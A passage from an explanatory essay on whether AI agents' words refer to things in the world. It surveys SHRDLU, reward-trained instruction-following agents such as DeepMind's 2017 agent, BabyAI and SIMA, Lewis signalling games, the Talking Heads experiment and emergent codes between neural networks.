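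5. Once :B6 is clear, the hand can move to the centre of its top, grasp it and rise.

The finished plan is a list of just three kinds of action: moving the hand, grasping and letting go. The program completes the plan before it moves anything. If a step turns out to be impossible, it goes back and tries another, such as putting :B7 somewhere else. After the hand has moved, the screen shows the new arrangement, the stored facts have :B7 resting on the table, and the program prints "OK".

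### How the program explains what it did

Later in the conversation, the user tells SHRDLU to build a stack that includes a small red cube. A green pyramid is on the cube, so the hand moves the pyramid first. The user then asks when the program picked up the pyramid, and why.

SHRDLU can answer why it picked up the pyramid because it keeps a record of the larger goals it has carried out. Each record has a start time, a finish time and a reason, which is usually the larger goal that the action served. For a goal that came directly from the user, the reason is a special symbol meaning "because you asked me to". The program doesn't record every time the hand picks something up, but it does have a record of getting rid of the pyramid, which required picking it up. So it creates a record of the picking up, with getting rid of the pyramid as the reason, and replies that it did it "to get rid of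 it".

Each time the user asks why again, the program answers with the next higher goal. It got rid of the pyramid to clear the red cube, cleared the cube to put it on a large green cube, and did that to build the stack. It built the stack because the user had asked it to.

Three years later, Winograd warned in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (1974) that a good reply is weak evidence of understanding, because a special trick may have produced it. His example was ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist. Whenever a sentence contained the word "mother", ELIZA replied "Tell me more about your family", even if the sentence was about a prince whose mother was the queen. SHRDLU's explanations are better evidence, because they depend on what the program did. When the user asked why it had dropped a block that it had never dropped, it replied that it couldn't explain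 an event that hadn't happened.

SHRDLU could explain very little about its own abilities, though. When the user asked whether a pyramid could support another pyramid, SHRDLU found no example in the scene and replied that it didn't know. The user then told it to stack two pyramids, and it tried and failed. Winograd noted that the program could not examine its own procedures, which determined what it could do.

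### What connects "block" to a block

The dictionary entry for "block" points to the symbol #BLOCK, and the facts link that symbol to particular objects such as :B6. The facts also give the position of :B6, which the computer uses to draw the object and to move the hand to it. Each link is exact, and Winograd set up all of them.

On the sceptical reading, SHRDLU's words therefore have only borrowed meanings. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe Harnad's view that the symbols in such a program mean something only to the people who interpret them. We read #BLOCK as a symbol for blocks because it contains an English word. If a programmer replaced it everywhere with a meaningless string, the program would run as before. With different drawings, the same facts could describe crates in a warehouse.

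Winograd did not claim that symbols like #BLOCK had a meaning of their own. Winograd compared the concepts in a theory of language to forces in physics, which we cannot observe directly but use to predict what happens, and called such a concept "a fiction of the scientist". Winograd also accepted that people's concepts are circular, because the meaning of each depends on the others, much like the words in Harnad's dictionary. The important difference, Winograd thought, was that a computer can use its internal version of a sentence to carry out a command, answer a question or draw a conclusion. This shows that the symbols have a use, but a sceptic can accept that and still ask what they stand for.

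A more favourable reading is possible because a designer can give a part of a machine a function. Nobody trains a fuel gauge, but a gauge that shows "full" when the tank is empty is wrong. Winograd stored facts about which object supports which because the program often needs them to decide how to move things. If a programming error left out the fact that :B7 was on :B6, the hand would try to lift :B6 without clearing it. The missing fact would explain this failure, as the correct fact explains success. Shea's theory allows functions of this kind, and success semantics doesn't require a history of learning. But SHRDLU fails Coelho Mollo and Millière's test, because neither evolution nor learning selected its internal states. Dretske would exclude it for the same reason as the thermostat.

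Even on the favourable reading, SHRDLU's symbols are about simulated blocks. A fact about which object supports another can be wrong, because it has to match the objects' positions, but a block's stored position can hardly be wrong, because nothing else determines where the block is. The computer draws the scene from its stored facts. Winograd said that the three basic actions could in theory be sent to a real robot, which would have to get its facts from the scene through a camera. If someone moved a block while the camera was off, the stored position would be wrong.

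SHRDLU's words are linked to positions, sizes and movements in its simulated world, as well as to other words. However, the same person wrote the dictionary and built the world it describes, so the perfect match between them is not evidence that the program could connect words to anything its programmer had not prepared.

### Why the method did not spread beyond the blocks

SHRDLU's vocabulary was about 200 words. A user could add a word by defining it in terms of others. In the sample conversation, the user defines a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid. The program could then check whether the scene contained any steeples and build one.

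SHRDLU learned less from its users than it seemed to. Winograd admitted that a user could not teach it the word "face", as in the face of a block, because the program had no concept of a part of an object that is not itself an object. A programmer would have had to add that concept and then work out its consequences wherever the program dealt with parts.

Everyday sentences require much more knowledge than this. If someone puts a heavy book on a table and "it" breaks, "it" probably refers to the table, but if they put a butterfly's wing there instead, "it" probably refers to the wing. To tell which, a reader has to know how easily things break and what could break them. SHRDLU could settle such questions only with simple facts, such as that the box contains no block, or with rules about whole categories, such as that tables can't pick things up.

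Winograd chose the small world deliberately. The program rested on the belief that understanding language requires detailed knowledge of its subject, and Winograd noted in the 1974 lectures that a program to translate a newspaper would therefore need all the varied knowledge its readers have. Restricting the subject to toy blocks let Winograd supply the necessary knowledge by hand. It also made SHRDLU's success poor evidence that the method would work for other subjects, where a programmer would have to supply far more knowledge.

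By then Winograd had doubts about the design, and told the audience that the program contained many things "I would do very differently today". Winograd did not want them to treat SHRDLU as the definitive way to build such a system, and said that using larger structures of knowledge was one of the main problems still to solve. One lecture sketched a new way of representing knowledge that combined features of earlier ones.

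People had to program most of what SHRDLU knew instead of telling or teaching it, which the 1971 report had already listed as a weakness. The program could change its current plan after a failure, but not the procedures that produced the plan. Winograd suggested that a future version could remember which procedure had achieved a goal and try that one first the next time. A more advanced version might work out why a method had succeeded or failed, then change its procedures or write new ones.

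## Agents that learn instruction words by reward in simulated worlds

Winograd wrote every link between SHRDLU's words and its blocks by hand. Nearly fifty years later, Hermann, Hill and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, thought such hand-written rules too brittle for ordinary language. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), they described an agent that started without any words and learned them while earning rewards.

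The agent moves around simulated rooms shown from a first-person viewpoint, as in many video games. In the simplest task, it starts equally far from two objects and receives a one-word instruction that fits only one of them, such as "ladder", "red" or "striped". It earns a reward of 1 if it walks to the matching object and selects it, and −1 if it selects the other. The attempt ends when the agent has selected an object or taken 300 steps. The simulation chooses the objects and the instruction at random for each attempt.

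SHRDLU had a complete list of facts about its scene, but this agent must rely on what it sees. At each step it receives an image of 84 by 84 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for the amounts of red, green and blue. It also receives the instruction, in which each word is represented only by its number in a dictionary. Nothing in the input indicates that "red" is a colour word or that it relates to the pixels.

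### Why reward alone was not enough

A single neural network turns these inputs into movements. One part compresses the image into a shorter list of numbers, and another turns the instruction into a list of 128 numbers. A third part joins the two lists. The last part, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, calculates a probability for each possible movement and estimates how much reward is still to come. If a series of movements earns more reward than estimated, training makes those movements more likely in similar situations.

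Hermann and colleagues tried to teach the agent 59 words in this way, and it learned nothing in millions of attempts. It received a reward only when it selected an object, which was rare compared with the number of images it saw. So they added four tasks that let the network learn from more of its experience:

- predict the next image from the current image and the chosen movement;
- predict the instruction word from the current image;
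- predict the coming reward;
- practise estimating future reward on stored experience.

The agent learned fastest with all four. The word-prediction task matters most here because it doesn't use the reward, yet it adjusts the same parameters that the agent uses to process images and words when it acts. Since the room always contains an object that fits the instruction, the word "red" accompanies images of red things more often than chance, and the task strengthens that association. The agent therefore resembles AlexNet, which learned from labelled pictures, as much as it resembles Dretske's bird, which learned from the taste of red pellets. So the experiment doesn't show that reward by itself can connect words to things. But the agent learned to walk to the named object because of the reward, since predicting words would not have given it any reason to do so.

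### From "red" and "ladder" to "red ladder"

Even with the extra tasks, the agent needed thousands of attempts before it showed any sign of knowing a word. To find out why, Hermann and colleagues taught 20 shape words, including "banana", "saxophone" and "zebra", to agents with different amounts of experience. Agents that had already learned "ball" and "tv" learned the new words much faster than untrained agents. Since they had learned only two words, they probably benefited mostly from having learned to see and move. Learning also seemed to speed up as an agent's vocabulary grew.

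The researchers held back some combinations of words during training. For example, an agent might learn "red" and "ladder" but never receive the instruction "red ladder" until the test. The wrong object in the test also came from the held-back combinations, so the agent couldn't find the right one by ruling out something familiar. The agents handled the new combinations well, even when they had trained only on two-word phrases and so had to work out what each word contributed. Agents that had learned "larger" and "smaller" with ten shapes applied the words almost perfectly to other shapes. With "lighter" and "darker", they did better than chance on new colours but made more mistakes.

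How well such knowledge transfers depends on the agent's surroundings. In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent* (2019), Hill, Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to lift ten objects and to put three of them on a bed, then told the agents to put the other seven there. Some agents acted in a three-dimensional room seen in first person, and others in a two-dimensional grid seen whole from above. Both groups mastered the training tasks, but with the other seven objects the first group succeeded 63% of the time and the second only 40%. When the researchers centred the grid view on the agent and showed only the squares around it, success rose to 60%, so most of the advantage came from the viewpoint. Hill and colleagues think it helps that the agent always occupies the same place in its own view.

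They also compared an agent with a classifier that had almost the same network. The agent had to walk to the object that matched a phrase such as "red ball", while the classifier had to answer "left" or "right" after seeing one still image. On new combinations of colour and shape, the agent scored 100% and the classifier 80%. Hill and colleagues attribute the difference to the many angles and distances from which the agent saw each object as it approached. A classifier trained on video might therefore have done as well without acting.

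### The cost of a simple instruction

In *BabyAI*, Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) measured how much training an agent needed to carry out simple instructions at least 99% of the time. The agent moves around a two-dimensional world containing coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors. Its instructions come from a small artificial subset of English that still allows more than 10¹⁹ different instructions. A program checks whether the agent has carried out each instruction.

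The researchers trained agents in two ways. In imitation learning, an agent copied demonstrations by a hand-written program that stood in for a human teacher. In reinforcement learning, an agent earned a reward only for completing the whole task, and the reward was larger if it took fewer steps.

| Task, in one room with other objects present | Demonstrations needed | Rewarded attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
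| Go to the red ball | 50,000–62,000 | 261,000–334,000 |
| Go to whichever object the instruction names | 149,000–193,000 | 903,000–1,114,000 |
| Put one named object next to another | 245,000–323,000 | 2,186,000–2,727,000 |

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimated that learning would have to become at least a thousand times more efficient before people could teach such an agent themselves. Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2020) later reported in *BabyAI 1.1* that small changes to the network reduced the number of rewarded attempts needed by up to a factor of three.

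### Agents that start with a language model

Researchers have since avoided most of this training by starting from a model that has already learned a language. Two agents from Google DeepMind show the change. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (SIMA Team, 2024) describes the first, SIMA 1, which was meant to ground language in many commercial video games and research simulations at once. SIMA 1 learned its language from scratch, so it knew only the words in the descriptions of gameplay that it trained on.

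The SIMA Team (2025) built the next version, SIMA 2, from Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's pre-trained models. SIMA 2 receives images of the screen and writes text, which a program converts into key presses and mouse movements. The team fine-tuned it mainly on recordings of people playing games, paired with instructions that matched what the players did. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using automatic checks of whether it had completed a task or answered a question correctly.

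SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced human players in the games it had trained on. Much of its language clearly came from Gemini. When a user told it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it reasoned that this meant the red house and went there. It also followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin Chinese, although all its game training was in English. It chopped down a tree when a user sent an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji.

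Without the extra training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the tasks in these games, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. The SIMA Team concluded that acting well in such worlds is a separate ability that models must learn. However, the low scores don't show that Gemini's words referred to nothing before that training. A person who has never held a game controller may know what "red house" means and still fail to reach the red house.

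SIMA 2 appears to have no direct successor yet. In *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced a new generator of interactive worlds in late October 2026, and Google DeepMind's website still listed SIMA 2 among its latest breakthroughs. But general-purpose models can now play some games without game-specific training. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the final opponent in the game. The agents wrote short programs to control their players and read text reports of the results, without seeing any images of the game. They killed the dragon after 2,783 programs, 605 deaths and a little over 27 hours.

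The agents recorded what they learned in shared notes and reusable code. Their words guided their actions accurately, even though they received all their information about the game as text. One agent threw two magical objects that fly towards the nearest underground stronghold, calculated where their paths would cross, and came within 43 metres of the stronghold's portal. If the agents' word "stronghold" refers to anything, then on a selection-based theory its reference must come from the model's earlier training, because no reward in this game shaped the word.

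### What "red" stands for

The 2017 agent is a simpler case, because it had no language before its training in the simulation. Coelho Mollo and Millière's first condition requires an internal state that carries information about redness. The agent's success with "red ladder" is good evidence that it has one, since something in the network must vary with colour regardless of shape. Their second condition requires that learning selected the state because it carries this information. This is also plausible, because such a state would help the agent predict the word and choose the right object. A more direct test would be to change the state and see whether the agent went to an object of another colour, much as Nanda and colleagues changed Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

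Even if the agent passed this test, the state might be about the surface colour of the simulated object, a pattern in the pixels, or whatever earned reward. As with the frog, training alone may not settle which. Hermann and colleagues concluded that the agent did not simply tie words to pixel activations. Their results rule out that it tied "red" to a fixed arrangement of pixels, since a red ladder and a red ball produce different shapes in the image. But it could still have tied "red" to a range of pixel colours anywhere in the image, because a red ladder's pixels would also fall within that range.

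Coloured lighting could show whether an agent responds to surface colour or pixel colour when it hears "red". Suppose a red lamp shines on a white ladder, so that its pixels match those of a red ladder in ordinary light. Beside it is a red object that looks grey under a lamp of another colour. If the agent goes to the white ladder, it is responding to pixel colour. If it goes to the red object, it must be using the rest of the scene to allow for the lighting, as people often do.

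But choosing the white ladder would not settle what the state is about. On Neander's theory, a state can respond to one thing as a means of responding to another, so the agent might have made a mistake about surface colour. It would help more to vary the lighting during training while still basing the reward on surface colour. A state that tracked only pixels would then often lead to the wrong object, and training would favour one that tracked the surface.

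An experiment by Hill and colleagues shows why such variety matters. They taught agents instructions such as "find not a box", which meant finding the other object in the room. Agents that practised with six objects followed the training instructions perfectly, but with new objects they succeeded only 40% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers suspect that these agents had learned to treat "not a box" as "one of the other familiar objects", which earned just as much reward during training. Agents that practised with 100 objects succeeded 78% of the time with new ones.

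Redness is easier to distinguish from whatever earned reward. A red object earned a reward of 1 when the instruction was "red", but −1 when the instruction was "blue" and the other object was blue. A state that responds to red things regardless of the instruction therefore doesn't track reward. The network may also contain a state that means roughly "this is the object to choose", which does track reward, but that state would respond to blue things as readily as red ones.

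Hermann and colleagues later trained a single agent on instructions that used colour words in different ways, such as to pick the blue object next to the red object, or the blue object in the room with the red floor. In both examples the red thing is only a landmark, and the agent earns its reward by choosing the blue object. The agent learned these tasks, so its use of "red" was not just a tendency to approach red things for a reward.

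As a further test, researchers could start rewarding a trained agent for choosing blue objects when the instruction is "red". If an internal state represents redness, it should keep responding to red objects while the agent learns a new response to the word. If the state represents whatever earns reward, it should start responding to blue objects instead. The agent would make the same choices in both cases, so researchers would have to look inside the network to tell them apart.

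### Whether a simulated ladder can be a referent

Hill and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' experience is not real. Still, a simulated ladder consists of values in a computer's memory that determine what the agent sees, what it bumps into and when it earns a reward. These values lie outside the agent's network and outside language, so a function that depends on them is world-involving.

The 2017 agent can also be wrong about the objects, whereas SHRDLU could hardly be wrong about where its blocks were. The agent has no access to the simulation's records and has to identify each object from the image. If it mistakes a pencil for a ladder, the simulation doesn't change to match its mistake, and the agent loses its reward.

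On theories that base content on selection, the agent's word "ladder" therefore more plausibly refers to the simulated ladder than to any real one. Real ladders influenced the people who designed the simulated one, but they played no part in whether the agent succeeded. If ladders had never existed and the designers had invented the shape, the training would have gone the same way. If the word refers to real ladders because the designers intended it to, then its meaning is borrowed from the designers, as with SHRDLU.

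Redness in BabyAI is even further from real redness. The agent receives a symbolic description of the squares in front of it, not an image, so a red ball differs from a green one only in a code. If the researchers' screen showed the red balls as green, the agent would learn in the same way. Its word "red" can still refer to a property of objects in its world, but the people watching call that property a colour only for convenience.

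Unlike the 2017 agent, SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, which had trained on text and images before it played any games, many of them descriptions or photographs of real things. If this training connected "red" and "tomato" to real colours and real tomatoes, SIMA 2 may be applying those words to simulated objects much as people do when they talk about a house in a game. Its rewards would then have taught it how to act on words that already referred to something. If the training did not connect the words to real things, the game rewards have the same limit as they did for the 2017 agent.

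More realistic simulations may weaken this limit. SIMA 2 trained only in games and research simulations, but it could find its way to named places in lifelike scenes from Genie 3, an earlier version of Google DeepMind's world generator. This shows that its states respond to things that look real, but it doesn't show that training selected them for doing so. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* web page, the newest version uses another Gemini model to base its worlds on how real things look and behave. If developers corrected such a simulation whenever its ladders differed from real ones, real ladders would have some influence on which actions earned reward. That influence would still pass through the simulation, whereas a real ladder would directly affect whether a robot succeeded in carrying it.

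## Signals that agents invent for themselves

When an agent learns the word "red" through reward, a sceptic can argue that the word borrows its meaning from English, whose speakers already use it for red things. Words that agents invent have no earlier meaning to borrow, so if one stands for something in the world, the agents' own dealings with the world must have connected the two.

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described the simplest model of how this could happen, a game between a sender and a receiver. Chance puts the world into one of several states. The sender sees the state and sends a signal, and the receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one correct act. If the receiver chooses it, both players earn the same payoff, and otherwise neither earns anything. Lewis called the players' strategies a signalling system if the act always matches the state.

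Suppose the state is rain or sun, the receiver can take an umbrella or a sunhat, and the sender can send signal 1 or signal 2. One signalling system uses signal 1 for rain and signal 2 for sun, and the other does the reverse. Both work equally well, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Lewis assumed that rational players would choose their strategies knowing each other's situation. In *Signals*, the philosopher Skyrms (2008) asked whether players could arrive at a signalling system without reasoning about it.

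### A code learned from two balls in an urn

Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, simulated a simple way of learning. The sender has one urn for rain and one for sun, each containing a ball marked "signal 1" and a ball marked "signal 2". The receiver has an urn for each signal, containing a ball marked "umbrella" and a ball marked "sunhat". In each round, the sender draws a ball at random from the urn for the current weather and sends the signal marked on it. The receiver then draws a ball at random from the urn for that signal and performs the act marked on it. Both players put their balls back. If the act suited the weather, each also adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from. Otherwise, they add nothing.

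At first the players succeed half the time. Here is how three rounds might go, if rain and sun are equally likely:

| Round | Weather | Signal | Act | Result | Chance of success in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rain | 1 | Umbrella | Success | 51% |
| 2 | Sun | 1 | Umbrella | Failure | 51% |
| 3 | Sun | 2 | Sunhat | Success | 56% |

After the third round, each urn contains two balls that fit the code "1 for rain, 2 for sun" and one that doesn't. The players succeed if both draw a ball that fits (probability 2/3 × 2/3) or if neither does, because the two mistakes cancel out (probability 1/3 × 1/3). Their chance of success is therefore 5/9, or about 56%. If each half of the code succeeds nine times and nothing else does, every urn will contain ten balls that fit and one that doesn't, and the chance will be about 83%.

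Each success makes further successes of the same kind more likely. Over a million rounds, Barrett's players typically succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. In three of 1,000 simulations they were still below 80% at that point, but they improved when the simulation continued. Skyrms reports a proof that players who learn this way will reach a signalling system with probability one if there are two equally likely states. Which of the two systems they reach depends on luck in the early rounds.

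### How much information a signal carries

Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how much the signal changes the probability of each state. For a given state, the measure is

log₂ [ P(state | signal) / P(state) ]

where P(state) is the probability of the state before the signal and P(state | signal) is its probability given the signal. The result is in bits. If the signal makes the state more likely, the result is positive, and if it makes the state less likely, the result is negative. To get the total amount of information in the signal, we average the results for all the states, giving each state a weight equal to its probability after the signal. In the weather game, signal 1 gradually comes to carry one bit:

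| Stage | Probability of rain, given signal 1 | Result for rain | Result for sun | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| After the three rounds above | 2/3 | 0.42 | −0.58 | 0.08 bits |
| Ten balls to one in every urn | 10/11 | 0.86 | −2.46 | 0.56 bits |
| Signalling system | 1 | 1 | −∞ | 1 bit |

One bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities, so a signal that picks out one of four equally likely states carries two bits. Skyrms treats a signal's content as the full list of how much it changes the probability of each state, so a signal can have content even if it only makes a state somewhat more likely.

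A signal can carry all this information without helping the players. Suppose the sender always sends signal 1 in rain, but the receiver always responds to it by taking the sunhat. The signal still carries one bit about the weather and one bit about what the receiver will do, yet the players fail every time. Skyrms says it seems natural to conclude that the information has not got through.

Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, distinguish two kinds of content. A signal's informational content is the probability of each state given the signal. Its functional content is the state or states in which the receiver's response benefits the players enough to help explain why both keep using the signal. A signal has functional content only if evolution or learning maintains the players' strategies. To decide whether the benefit is large enough, Shea and colleagues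 compare it with the best average result the players could achieve without signals.

In one example, a sender has only two signals for three equally likely states and uses the same signal for the first two. The receiver's response to that signal earns 7 in the first state and 4 in the second. Without signals, the players could average 4 by always choosing the same act, so the signal brings no benefit in the second state. Its informational content is "state 1 or state 2", but its functional content is just "state 1".

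Functional content also allows a signal to be false. In another example, males can make a costly display to females, who benefit from mating only if the male is of high quality. All the high-quality males display, but so do a third of the low-quality ones, and females accept half of the males that display. A displaying male is equally likely to be of high or low quality, so the display's informational content rules out neither. But both sides gain from mating only when the male is of high quality, so the display's functional content is that the male is of high quality. A theory based only on correlation could not explain why a low-quality male's display is false.

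### How learning gets stuck

Now suppose it is sunny nine days out of ten. A receiver who ignores the signals and always takes the sunhat will be right 90% of the time. Skyrms, in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, considers a population in which every receiver does this, while half the senders always send signal 1 and half always send signal 2. A new receiver who acted on the signals would be right only half the time, because the signals have nothing to do with the weather. A few new senders who used different signals for rain and sun would gain nothing, because the receivers ignore them. The population can therefore stay as it is, with a success rate of 90% and signals that carry no information.

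The problem is less serious if a few members of each generation change strategy at random. Josef Hofbauer and Simon Huttegger calculated that signalling then evolves from almost any starting point unless one state has a probability above about 0.78. A signal for a rare state can also evolve if the payoffs are large enough. For example, a predator may seldom appear, but ignoring a warning about it could be fatal. Skyrms had called the emergence of meaning "a moral certainty" in 1996, but wrote "I was wrong" after working through these cases.

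Learning from urns can also get stuck when there are more than two states, even if they are equally likely. After a million rounds in Barrett's simulations, players still succeeded less than 80% of the time in about 10% of games with three states, 22% with four and 59% with eight. With three states, the players who got stuck used one signal for two of the states and two signals for the third, so they succeeded only about two thirds of the time. With four states, removing a ball after each failure reduced the proportion of unsuccessful games from 22% to less than 1%, but removing two balls raised it slightly above 22%. Shearer proves in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* that a different learning rule always reaches the best possible signalling system when there are as many signals as states, however unequal the states' probabilities.

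### Reports and commands

In a signalling system, a signal can correlate perfectly with both rain and taking an umbrella, so it could mean "it is raining" or "take an umbrella". *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012) describes such signals as apparent hybrids of assertions and commands, and credits Lewis with noticing this in 1969.

*Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen, 2025) reviews several attempts to distinguish reports from commands. Huttegger built on Lewis's suggestion that the difference lies in who has to deliberate. If a predator is about to attack, the sender works out what to do and the receiver obeys at once, so the signal is a command. If the predator is further away, the sender only tells the receiver about it and the receiver decides which tree to climb, so the signal is a report. Michael Franke objected that linguists don't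 identify commands by finding out who deliberated.

Kevin Zollman objected that in Huttegger's game every signal still carries perfect information about both the state and the act. He proposed a game with two receivers who have to do different things. In one solution, the sender gives both receivers the same signal and each responds in its own way. The signal then reveals the state but not the act, so Zollman counts it as a report. In another solution, the sender gives each receiver a different signal, and both would respond to any given signal in the same way. Each signal then reveals the act but not the state, so Zollman counts it as a command.

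Chen's own game produces both kinds of signal at once. The sender sees two facts, the receiver sees a third, and each signal has two parts. The first fact determines whether the third matters. In some solutions, one part of the signal shows whether the receiver can act immediately or must also consider the third fact, and the other part corresponds to the second fact. Chen compares the first part to the grammatical difference between "close the door" and "the door is closed". But only eight of the 24 solutions with perfect success work like this. In the other 16, at least some parts of the signals do not correspond to any single fact.

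Whether a signal is a report or a command may not matter much for referential grounding, because the weather and the umbrella are both outside language. But the dispute shows that players can coordinate perfectly without settling whether their signals are about the weather or the umbrella.

### The Talking Heads

In these games, the researcher decides in advance what the possible states are, whereas agents in a physical environment have to work out which differences are worth naming. *The Talking Heads experiment* (Steels, 2015) describes a public experiment from 1999 in which software agents did this. At each site, two agents at a time took control of a pair of movable cameras facing a whiteboard with coloured shapes, played a round of a guessing game and then made way for others. Agents could also travel over the internet between sites in Paris, Brussels and Antwerp.

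A round had five steps:

1. The speaker turned its camera to part of the whiteboard, and the hearer turned its own camera to the same part. Each agent divided its image into objects and measured properties such as their position, colour and size on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. The speaker chose one object and looked for a category that distinguished it from the others. For example, if a triangle had a horizontal position of 0.35 and a rectangle had one of 0.70, the category "0 to 0.5" would pick out the triangle.
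3. The speaker produced a word that it associated with this category. If it had no such word, it made one up from random syllables.
4. The hearer found a category that it associated with the word, applied it to its own image and pointed its camera at the object that fitted.
5. The round succeeded if this was the object that the speaker had chosen.

Each agent kept a score for every link between a word and a category. After a success, both agents raised the score of the link they had used and lowered the scores of competing links. After a failure, they lowered the score of the link they had used. The speaker then pointed its camera at the right object, and the hearer stored a guess about what the word might have meant. Agents that lacked a suitable category could create one by dividing a range in two, and they discarded categories that weren't useful.

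The first experiment lasted four months. Almost 2,000 agents played 400,000 rounds, and the success rate was mostly between 70% and 80% for the first half. The agents produced about 8,000 words and 500 categories, but eight words accounted for about 80% of use. Four were for positions and four for colours or brightness. The word for "left" was "wogglesplat", which the agents came to prefer over several alternatives.

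Agents sometimes disagreed about a word without noticing. Some used "bozopite" for objects with a large area and others for wide objects, and since wide objects usually have a large area, both uses tended to succeed. Steels, Kaplan and colleagues explain in *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning* that agents separate such meanings only when they encounter enough objects that fit one but not the other, such as tall, narrow ones. The area meaning eventually became dominant. More varied surroundings made the word's meaning more definite, as varied lighting might for the word "red".

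Pointing was essential because the agents had no access to each other's categories. At a later exhibition in London, underground trains shook the cameras out of position, so the agents received wrong information about which object the other one meant, and their success rate fell sharply. Steels and colleagues also varied the reliability of pointing in a simulation. When pointing was very unreliable, no shared vocabulary formed. Once the agents had a vocabulary, they kept communicating successfully even when pointing became unreliable again. The agents therefore needed reliable feedback from outside language to establish their words, but not in every later round.

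In the experiment, the invented word "wogglesplat" clearly meets Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions. The agents' category for the word carried information about an object's horizontal position, and the agents kept using the category because this information helped them pick out the right object. Researchers could also read the category directly from an agent's memory. Since "wogglesplat" is not an English word, only the agents' earlier rounds can explain why a hearer turned its camera to the left when it received the word.

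Members of the public could also teach the agents human words, but the agents did not always use them as people do. Early in the experiment, Steels noticed that their word "green" seemed to mean red. On a theory that bases meaning on the agents' own history, it did mean red, because it worked among them for picking out red objects. This use would have been a mistake if the agents had borrowed the word's meaning from English.

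The designers still programmed the rules of the game, made the agents cooperate, and chose which properties the agents could measure. The agents invented words for ranges of horizontal position, but they couldn't have invented one for a property their programs didn't measure.

### Neural networks invent codes

Later researchers used neural networks, which need no ready-made list of properties. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, argued that machines meant for conversation should learn language by using it, not just by absorbing text. They had two networks play a version of Lewis's game with photographs. Both networks saw the same two pictures of different kinds of thing, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The sender knew which was the target and chose one symbol from a fixed vocabulary. The receiver, given the symbol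 and the pictures in random order, tried to choose the target. If it was right, both networks received a reward of 1.

The networks learned to succeed at the game, but it wasn't clear that their symbols stood for kinds of thing. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore showed the two networks different pictures of the same kinds. If the target was a beaver, the sender saw one beaver and the receiver saw another. The networks could no longer rely on details that appeared in only one photograph, and early evidence suggested that their symbols had come closer to standing for kinds.

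Unlike many invented codes, human vocabulary is also compositional. The words "red" and "ladder" each contribute something to "red ladder" that they also contribute to other phrases. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017) describes two networks that had to exchange information about the properties of objects, such as colour and shape. They always succeeded almost perfectly, but their codes were not compositional. If the vocabulary was large enough, for example, the network that answered questions ignored them and gave every object its own symbol. With four colours and four shapes, this code needs 16 symbols, while a compositional code needs only eight. The researchers had to restrict the networks more and more to push them towards compositional codes.

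The unrestricted networks were rewarded only for identifying the objects they met, so they had no incentive to do anything but name each object separately. That is a poor strategy only when new combinations appear. Even a signal with several parts may not be compositional, as in the sixteen solutions to Chen's game whose parts did not all correspond to single facts. LaCroix (2025) argues formally in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals* that syntax alone cannot produce compositionality in signalling games. One response is to change the receiver. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) studies receivers that learn from the parts of a signal and can therefore come to understand it compositionally.

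### Success at describing noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated both versions of the picture game and examined how the networks represented the pictures. A network already trained to recognise objects had turned each photograph into a list of 4,096 numbers, and pictures of similar things tended to have similar lists. The sender and receiver each turned this list into its own representation. Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how similar each pair of pictures was in the sender's representations, in the receiver's and in the original lists, then compared the three sets of similarities.

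In the successful runs of the same-picture game, the sender and receiver agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98, but each correlated only 0.33 with the original lists. For example, two pictures of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the original lists but −0.27 in the sender, while the similarity between pictures of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. The avocado pictures should have become more similar if the networks had been learning to treat all avocados alike.

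The researchers then replaced the list for each photograph with random numbers, so neither "picture" contained an object. The receiver could get half the answers right by guessing.

| Networks trained on | Same pictures | Different pictures | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The networks' success with noise shows that their method of communicating did not depend on recognising objects. Together with the avocado result, this makes it unlikely that their symbols stood for beavers, bayonets or any other familiar kind. Success with noise doesn't by itself prove that the networks had no concept of a beaver, since people who know what beavers are can also describe random patterns to each other.

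Bouchacourt and Baroni concluded that the symbols marked a comparison between the two pictures. When they swapped which noise pattern was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the networks had 100 symbols. If each pattern had a fixed label, and the labels were equally common, two patterns would still have different labels 99% of the time.

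A better reason is that the researchers found the same general results with only two symbols. If each symbol stood for a fixed class of picture, and the two classes were equally common, both pictures would belong to the same class about half the time. In those cases the receiver would have to guess, so the networks would succeed at most about 75% of the time. To do better, they could use one symbol for "the picture with more of this feature" and the other for "the picture with less".

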